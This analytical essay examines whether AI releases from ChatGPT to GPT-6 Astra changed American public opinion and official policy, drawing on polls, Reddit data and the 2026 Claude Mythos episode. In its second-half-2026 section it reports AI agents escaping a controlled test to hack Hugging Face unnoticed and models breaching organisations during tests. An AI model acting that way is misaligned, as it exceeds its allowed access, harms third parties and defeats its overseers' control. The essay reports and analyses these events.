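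*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024) tested how a demonstration of AI affects opinions about its use in public debates. Participants first judged some material without knowing its source and answered questions about using AI in debates. They answered the questions again after learning that AI had been involved. More than 90% kept their opinions. Those who changed tended to view AI in debates more favorably and also to see a greater need for regulation. The experiment may understate the effect, because people like to be consistent when they answer twice in one sitting, but it gives no reason to expect a short demonstration to frighten many people.

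### From reasoning models to GPT-5

OpenAI's o1, released to paying users on 12 September 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning model", a model that works through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its successor o3, announced that December and released the following April, did better still. But people who used the models for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe or writing a polite email, would have seen little difference.

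OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Yoshua Bengio told the *Financial Times* that this made a law like California's SB 1047 more urgent. The bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, was then awaiting the governor's decision. A policy window seemed open, since the proposal was finished and OpenAI itself had called its new model riskier, but the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September.

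DeepSeek R1 did cause alarm, but the alarm was about Chinese competition and data going to China. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that cheap Chinese models would need fewer of its chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, much as governments had treated AlphaGo as a reason to catch up. Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted the app on official devices, and Italy's data protection authority blocked it. R1 may also have contributed to Americans' gloomier view of AI in early 2025. But when Quinnipiac University polled them in April, the concern they shared was about AI's effect on the youngest generation, which has little to do with R1.

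In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. By the reasoning of the die example, specialists who shared those odds should have revised their expectations sharply. The public had no reason to do so, since few people knew the odds or could follow the problems. The same week, the White House published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*, which Trump had ordered in January.

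GPT-5 followed on 7 August, free to everyone. OpenAI treated its reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a category for models that might help novices cause serious harm. Many users were disappointed with GPT-5. Pew found almost the same level of concern in June 2025, before the olympiad and GPT-5, as in June 2026. California enacted a law on frontier AI seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, but its sponsor had introduced the first version in January.

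### What ChatGPT's users talked about

Polls taken months apart can miss a short scare, but posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, offer a daily record. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted them into topics, including one on societal collapse and existential threats.

That topic accounted for 1.9% of posts in January 2023 and reached a later peak of 1.3% in April 2025. The overall change was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of topics they tested. Posts about AI's general effects on society, including risks and controversies, also held steady at about 4.5%. Predictions about what AI would do next fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Rauchfleisch and colleagues cite a similar finding for Japanese Twitter users, who at first discussed what the technology might become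 and later what they could use it for.

Dai and colleagues also looked for changes in trend at twelve OpenAI releases. Talk of collapse rose and then fell during 2023, and later rose slowly until o3 came out on 16 April 2025. It then declined, whereas a release that frightened users should have increased it. These turning points are uncertain because they appeared in only 50 to 70% of the analyses repeated on resampled posts. The method is also poor at detecting spikes that last a few days, and the twelve dates include neither GPT-4's launch in March 2023 nor DeepSeek R1's release.

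The share of forum posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and the share about attachment to it grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8%. Both began rising at about the time of GPT-4o's release, though Dai and colleagues do not say that the model caused the increases. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the forum received 4,898 posts in about a week, several times the usual rate. More than a quarter complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 30% of those complaints involved emotional attachment or support. Many users were upset because OpenAI had taken away a model they liked, which is different from fearing a more capable one.

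People who post on r/ChatGPT would notice a leap in capability, but they did not respond to new models with more talk of catastrophe. They are not typical of the public, however. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated, and anyone frightened enough to avoid ChatGPT is unlikely to join a forum about it.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the nine leaps that raised little concern with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its entries describe the general public's position in the first weeks or months after each release, and several are debatable.

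| Leap | Free public access | Layperson can judge the result | Stated threat | Prominent people raising alarm | New to its audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Small version at first | Yes | Yes, misuse | Few | Yes, but a small audience |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No | Yes | Yes, misuse | Few | Yes, but a small audience |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Image generators (2022) | Yes, from August | Yes | Yes, fakes and artists' work | Artists, one legislator | Yes |
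| **ChatGPT (2022)** | Yes | Yes | Little | Not at first | Yes |
| **GPT-4 (2023)** | Mostly paid | Partly | Yes | Yes, many | Partly |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Yes, limited | Yes | Little | Yes, departing staff | Mainly the voice |
| o1 and o3 (2024–25) | Mostly paid | Hardly | Yes, weapons | Few | Little |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes, China and data | Yes, about rivalry | Little |
| Olympiad gold (2025) | No | No | No | Few | Little |
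| GPT-5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, weapons | Few | Little |

Free access is not enough to raise concern, because Stable Diffusion, R1 and GPT-5 were all free and raised little. Official warnings are not enough either. OpenAI issued them for GPT-2, o1 and GPT-5 without alarming many people, whereas ChatGPT caused alarm despite launching with little more than a caution about wrong answers. People may discount a company's warnings about its own product, or never read them.

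Most people did not react to AlphaFold 2, o1 or the olympiad systems, partly because they could not assess these advances for themselves. But concern also stayed flat after image generators and GPT-4o, even though anyone could see what they did. Being able to see a leap may be necessary but not sufficient for public alarm.

Alarm from prominent people fits the pattern better. It was scarce before 2023 and abundant that spring, when concern rose. But in May 2024, two well-known safety researchers left OpenAI in the same week as a famous demonstration, and their resignations had little effect. Fortune (2026) argues that such warnings had no public backlash to build on until 2026, when most Americans came to oppose new data centres, and that people saw OpenAI's troubles in 2024 as an internal company matter. This may explain the 2024 case, but it works less well as a general rule, because concern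 jumped in 2023, when, as Fortune notes, data centres were not yet a political issue. GPT-4 was also part of the reason prominent people spoke out, so their alarm isn't independent of the leap in capability.

Little new concern followed GPT-4 because chatbots were no longer novel. By then most people had encountered one, and each new model seemed like a better version of something familiar. Image generators are again an exception, since they were new, free and easy to judge but still raised little concern. This may be because fewer people used them. OpenAI counted about 1.5 million DALL-E users in September 2022, against an estimated 100 million for ChatGPT in January 2023. Pew's December 2022 survey also came less than four months after Stable Diffusion's release, perhaps too soon for a slow reaction to appear.

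Spring 2023 is the only time in the table when a very large audience encountered a new ability while many famous scientists called it dangerous. That combination is a reasonable explanation for the rise in concern, but the evidence is thin. The table has only eleven cases, while its five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 count as one episode because Pew's surveys cannot separate them. Because the table contains only one rise in concern, anything else unique to 2023 would fit equally well.

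### Had everyone who could be alarmed already been alarmed?

Models released after 2023 may also have raised little new concern because everyone inclined to worry about AI was already worried by the summer of that year. Some polls make this plausible. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a survey of 1,067 likely voters run with the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, 31% were very concerned about AI and another 41% were somewhat concerned. Only a quarter were not very or not at all concerned.

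Saturation, the idea that everyone likely to worry about AI already did, does not explain why the releases of 2024 failed to raise concern, because many people became worried later. Quinnipiac University found Americans markedly more pessimistic about AI in March 2026 than a year earlier, and concern among adults under 30 climbed steadily after 2024. Saturation also cannot explain why advances before ChatGPT raised little concern.

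YouGov's figures on extinction fit that explanation even less well. If everyone who could be alarmed had stayed alarmed, worry would have levelled off, but it fell during 2024 while the models improved. Habituation, in which people react less each time something is repeated, fits the fall better. It also fits r/ChatGPT, where users largely stopped speculating about the future and instead complained about lost conversations.

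## Did Claude Mythos Preview move officials without moving the public?

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 were free for anyone to use, and neither raised much concern. On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic did not make it available to the public. The same day, the heads of the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the chief executives of some of the country's largest banks about the model.

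### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Without human guidance, it found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described.

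Anthropic expected other developers, including less careful ones, to reach the same abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to repair their software first. It gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. It would not release such models more widely until it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. OpenAI had given a similar reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019, but published a small version immediately.

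These were a company's claims about its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded under a different name, tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

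Sceptics found support in the same results. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview did about as well as other recent models on easier tasks. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model, a gain that looks less dramatic than being the first to finish. It also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. DIGIT concluded that the matter was still undecided.

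The claim that Mythos Preview was on trend is harder to defend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that the institute estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A rival had caught up by early May, which suggests that Anthropic was only slightly ahead, but the whole field may have sped up.

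### From a warning to banks to a cancelled ceremony

The Trump administration had recently set out its opposition to heavy AI regulation in a four-page framework published on 20 March. The framework asked Congress to override burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) attributes the document to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI. But the framework also recommended that agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and their implications for national security.

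Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank CEOs to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, and a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) both date the meeting to Tuesday 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) dates it three days later, but the meeting was already in the news by then. If it took place on the day of the announcement, officials can hardly have been responding to public alarm. They already knew about the model, since Anthropic had briefed senior members of the government before the release.

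The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Regulators classify all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said there was "definitely a sense of urgency". The Bank of Canada met the country's large lenders that Friday to discuss the same risk.

The administration was feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". But on 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the concern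 that hackers could use such a model to break into the financial system, while banks and agencies could use it to find their own weaknesses first. The administration also wanted more access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Trump replied "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting, so he seems to have been less involved.

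On 4 May *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on AI that might include a government review of new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. The resulting draft was mild, with no licences or penalties, and developers could choose whether to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release.

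Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the ceremony a few hours before. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. A person familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". But the industry was divided, and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported the order. One person in the industry told Axios that there were also questions about why the Treasury should lead on software security, which other agencies usually handled.

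*The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's commentary of 29 May, concluded that Mythos had not ended the administration's dislike of regulation. Lee expected federal rules to stay on hold indefinitely, but Trump signed an order four days later.

### A voluntary scheme that soon looked compulsory

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump signed the order "quietly" on 2 June. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of such models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software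 flaws. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a role.

Biden's 2023 order made reporting compulsory and defined the models it covered mainly by the computing power used to train them. Trump's order defined them by what they could do to computer systems, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump's order never mentions Mythos or Anthropic, but it deals almost entirely with the danger that Anthropic described in April.

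A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos's underlying system, with safeguards to block its advanced cyber abilities. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to the full version, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. The company replied that the method worked in only one narrow case and would unlock similar abilities in GPT-5.5, which officials had not restricted.

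Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as if it were a weapon. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, suspected hostility. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government's vetting of models was now "not voluntary at all".

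The feud with Anthropic became a less convincing explanation two weeks later, on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request. Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*, counted this as the second such intervention in two weeks. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which had backed the order in May. Administration officials seem to have worried about what both companies' models could do, even if dislike of Anthropic made them harsher toward that company.

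The harshest measures did not last. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Mythos that same Friday evening and those on Fable the following Tuesday, 30 June. When the government dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 in July, a White House official told Axios that companies needed no permission and made their own release decisions. The written policy was therefore still voluntary at the end of June, but officials had twice shown they could hold back a model without it.

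### Was Mythos the reason?

Sacks, a prominent opponent of regulation, left the White House when his 130-day term ran out in late March, just before Anthropic's announcement, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. His absence may have made it easier for officials to draft an order, but he clearly kept his influence, since his calls to Trump in May did much to stop the signing. His departure also cannot explain why Bessent and Powell summoned bankers on the day they did.

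Voters' unhappiness with AI was a second pressure, with congressional elections due in November. GZERO Media noted that only a minority viewed AI positively, that more people feared for their jobs, and that many blamed data centres for rising energy costs. Chris McGuire, a former national security official, said that refusing to regulate AI at all would soon be "politically untenable". Axios described Trump as balancing the industry's wishes against anti-AI feeling in his own party. But an administration trying to calm voters would probably have said something about jobs or electricity bills. The June order mentions neither, and Trump signed it without a ceremony. Public anger may have made oversight less politically risky, but it doesn't explain why the order dealt with software flaws.

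There is little sign that foreign regulation mattered. The Canadian meeting followed the American one, and Trump spoke of China as a competitor, not as an example to copy. The American government had also declined to endorse the international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chaired.

The evidence that Mythos moved officials is unusually direct. Officials named the model, acted on the day it was announced and concentrated on the ability it had demonstrated. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) both link the proposed executive order to the model. The cancelled signing shows that, even after the demonstration, three men with access to the president could delay a voluntary scheme. Anthropic's conduct also deserves some of the credit for the official response. If the company had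 released the model without warning anyone, officials might have learned about its abilities much later, perhaps from an attack.

### What the Annenberg panel found

The Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to survey Americans before and after the announcement. Its first round ended on 20 March, the day of the White House framework, and its second ran from 16 June to 19 July. The percentages in the table are based on everyone interviewed in each round, about 1,300 people, while the changes are based only on the 1,241 who answered both times.

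| Answer | Feb–March | June–July | Change among the same people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the United States over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| I oppose new data centres in my area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

The best estimate is that pessimism about AI fell slightly. The 95% interval, the range of changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. That rules out a rise as large as the 14-point jump in 2023, or even one of 5 points, though the 2023 jump was on a different question. Pessimism may still have risen by a point or two, or not changed. Pew's measure of concern was 52% in June, the same as in 2023, which also suggests there was no large rise.

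The interval is weaker evidence about the effect of Mythos alone. Good news about AI could have offset whatever worry the model caused. A scare in April could also have faded before the second round began, ten weeks after the announcement. The figure is also a net change. The correlation between the two rounds was only 0.64 (identical answers would give 1), so many people did change their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out.

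The survey also shows no sign that attention grew. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first round and 76% in the second, although the question was not about Mythos. Support for more regulation may have risen a little. The interval for that change barely includes zero, and in the full samples the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%.

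The survey's results on data centres show that it could detect a large shift in opinion. Strong opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 31% to 44%, and total opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. Rozansky (2026), in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, describes the movement in opinion as "concentrated in one place". The growing opposition was to the buildings that house AI, not to the newest model's capabilities.

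### Believing in extinction without voting on it

A poll by the magazine The Argument suggests that many Americans already held alarming beliefs about AI without treating it as a political priority. The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, around the time Trump signed the order. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

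A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. Only about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI that highly, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the remaining voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI in their top two, so expecting extinction made hardly any difference to whether people treated AI as a priority. These ratios are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The figures also imply that most voters who prioritized AI had some other reason.

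The poll can't show whether Mythos changed anything, because it has no earlier round. The 27% may also be too high because the question named AI as the cause, a problem YouGov ran into in 2023. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see it affect their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not predict how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. One result in the same poll fits his view, as voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

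### Why the two audiences differed

Access partly explains the difference between officials and the public. Hardly anyone outside about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, so the public had no experience comparable to a first conversation with ChatGPT. Fable 5 was open to everyone in June, but only for three days before the shutdown and without the abilities that had alarmed the Treasury. Not all officials had tried Mythos Preview either. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads the defence of civilian government networks, still had no access. But senior officials had a briefing from Anthropic and could ask their own specialists whether to believe it.

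Those specialists mattered because the demonstration was technical. A flaw in OpenBSD meant little to most people, as AlphaFold 2's protein shapes had. But people can fear losing their savings to a computer attack without understanding how it works, so the technicality can't be the whole explanation. Laypeople also had to take Anthropic's word that such an attack had become more likely, and they could easily suspect the company of boasting about its product.

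The threat was also to institutions. Banks and software makers were obvious targets, so Mythos met Birkland's requirement of a concentrated harm better than ChatGPT had. The people responsible for those institutions reacted at once, and their customers could reasonably leave the problem to them. By contrast, people can see a data centre from the road and may blame it for their electricity bills. In the first Annenberg round, 38% of respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, and 14% expected a good one.

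Mythos Preview combined all three features, so this one case can't show which mattered most. Officials are also supposed to prepare for unlikely disasters, while voters choose among problems they already have. The Argument's poll makes this last difference look important, because the voters who expected extinction already thought AI was dangerous. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make these voters care more.

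## What raised concern in the second half of 2026?

Officials worried about what someone might do with Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, AI systems broke into a real company without the knowledge of the company running them. Within two months, OpenAI had also released its most capable model, and some of the industry's best-known figures had called for a slowdown. Polls that autumn produced some startling figures, but few repeated a question asked before July, and most of those that did found little change.

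### Incidents, a release and warnings

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. These incidents also showed how capable the agents were, since weaker ones could not have broken in.

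On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. As with o1 and Mythos Preview, Astra's most striking gains were in areas where few laypeople could judge them.

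The release seems to have played a small part in public discussion of AI's dangers. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* attributes national interest in AI to agents "running amok", researchers' warnings, and noisy data centres that raise electricity bills. Neither that article nor Reuters' report on its September poll mentions Astra. Quinnipiac University introduced its September results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". This is weak evidence, because journalists and pollsters choose what to mention, but they readily named ChatGPT in 2023.

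In July, people inside the industry issued a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly quit because he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman said he agreed. The heads of two leading laboratories now wanted to slow down, whereas few people at the leading laboratories had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

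The warnings reached many people quickly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said by 20 September that they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, although people may overstate how closely they follow the news. But in Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust could lead people to dismiss a warning as publicity, or to conclude that the situation must be serious if even these executives are worried.

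### The questions that pollsters had asked before

Several well-known surveys ended too early to measure any of this. The survey McClain and Park reported on ended on 28 June. The second round of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Gallup (2026) last asked its question in May. The table gives the earlier and latest readings for Gallup's series and for four others that continued into the autumn.

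| Opinion | Poll | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | Quinnipiac University | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (17–20 September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (voters) | Reuters/Ipsos | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (30 September to 5 October 2026) |
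| The government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike (voters) | Reuters/Ipsos | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (30 September to 5 October 2026) |

Concern may have grown in response to September's events, but chance could also have produced the rise from 36% in August to 39% in September. The 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but the September poll had only 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between the two is about 4.2 points. Even if the August figure were exact, the margin would be 3 points, as large as the rise.

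Quinnipiac University's figures are more useful because it polled in March and again in September, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had released Astra and Amodei had published his essay. The share expecting more harm than good from AI fell by 2 points, which the university describes as "little changed", and the share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%. If the September sample was about as large as March's, the margin of error for the change is roughly 4.7 points, so the share expecting more harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about 3 points.

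That question is about daily life, and an attack on a technology company may not change what people expect from AI at work or at school. The Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind is closer to the subject of the warnings. It shows no increase either, though the two polls were more than a year apart and opinion could have dipped and recovered in between, as worry about extinction did in YouGov's polls of 2024 and 2025. The figure looks even less remarkable beside an older Reuters/Ipsos poll. *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, 2023) reports that almost the same share thought in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. The wording differed, and the earlier poll covered all adults instead of voters, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

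Opposition to letting AI choose military targets did grow, by 8 points between the 2025 and 2026 polls. That is too large a change to attribute to chance if the 2025 poll was similar in size to the 2026 one, which surveyed 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters. But this has little to do with agents that escape a test. Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons also happened between the two polls and is a more plausible explanation.

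Gallup's 8-point rise came before the incidents, as did the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac University's series between April 2025 and March 2026. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) was already describing Americans as "increasingly turning against" AI. Gallup's 39% nearly matches its 2023 figure of 40%. On that question, Americans became less negative after 2023 and then more negative again, all before July 2026.

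YouGov's polls are the best evidence that something changed. The summary of its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious. These percentages compare parties rather than dates, so they don't show how large the rise was or when it began. Another limitation is that YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes polls of volunteers from his comparison and gives an extreme example of how they can fail. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

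A rise in YouGov's figures may also be confined to one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If break-ins by AI agents had frightened people regardless of their politics, both shares should have risen. The difference suggests that people base their view of AI partly on their view of the president, who has called warnings about it a hoax. The parties had started to diverge before the summer. Roser notes that in Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

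### High figures without a baseline

The autumn's most quoted poll results came from questions with no earlier published results, so they show how worried people were but not whether they had become more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and roughly as many wanted it to protect workers.

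Quinnipiac University found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% see a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction. The two results are compatible, because a person who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it without calling the risk high.

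The same difference in wording could mislead anyone looking for a trend. In the poll for The Argument that Jain described, 27% of voters in early June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults, not only voters, how high the risk was on 9–13 October and got 33%. The apparent 6-point rise coincided with the incidents, but it could come entirely from the different questions.

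Roser also notes that the share of negative answers depends partly on whether people can choose a middle one. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it and 52% were more concerned than excited. ABC News offered no neutral answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good. Half the respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure about AI's effect on society or gave no answer, which is one reason that only 39% called it negative. All five surveys that Roser compares used random samples and found more people negative than positive about AI. His article appeared on 16 November, and its most recent survey is the ABC News one from mid-October. The surveys don't show that the balance of opinion changed after July.

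### What people feared

After a summer of news about agents acting without permission, Americans still worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Neither source gives the balance before the Hugging Face attack, so fear of agents may have grown.

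Hacking was a prominent concern. In ABC News' October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for lost jobs and 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions. The incidents are an obvious reason, and Mythos Preview is another, since news coverage in April had been full of warnings about AI hacking. A spring poll with the same list of risks might have helped separate the two effects.

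Most people wanted AI companies to slow down. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When Quinnipiac University offered four policies, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But few people in the CBS News poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It is hard to both slow down and outpace China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of the rest of the world.

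### Can the dates separate the triggers?

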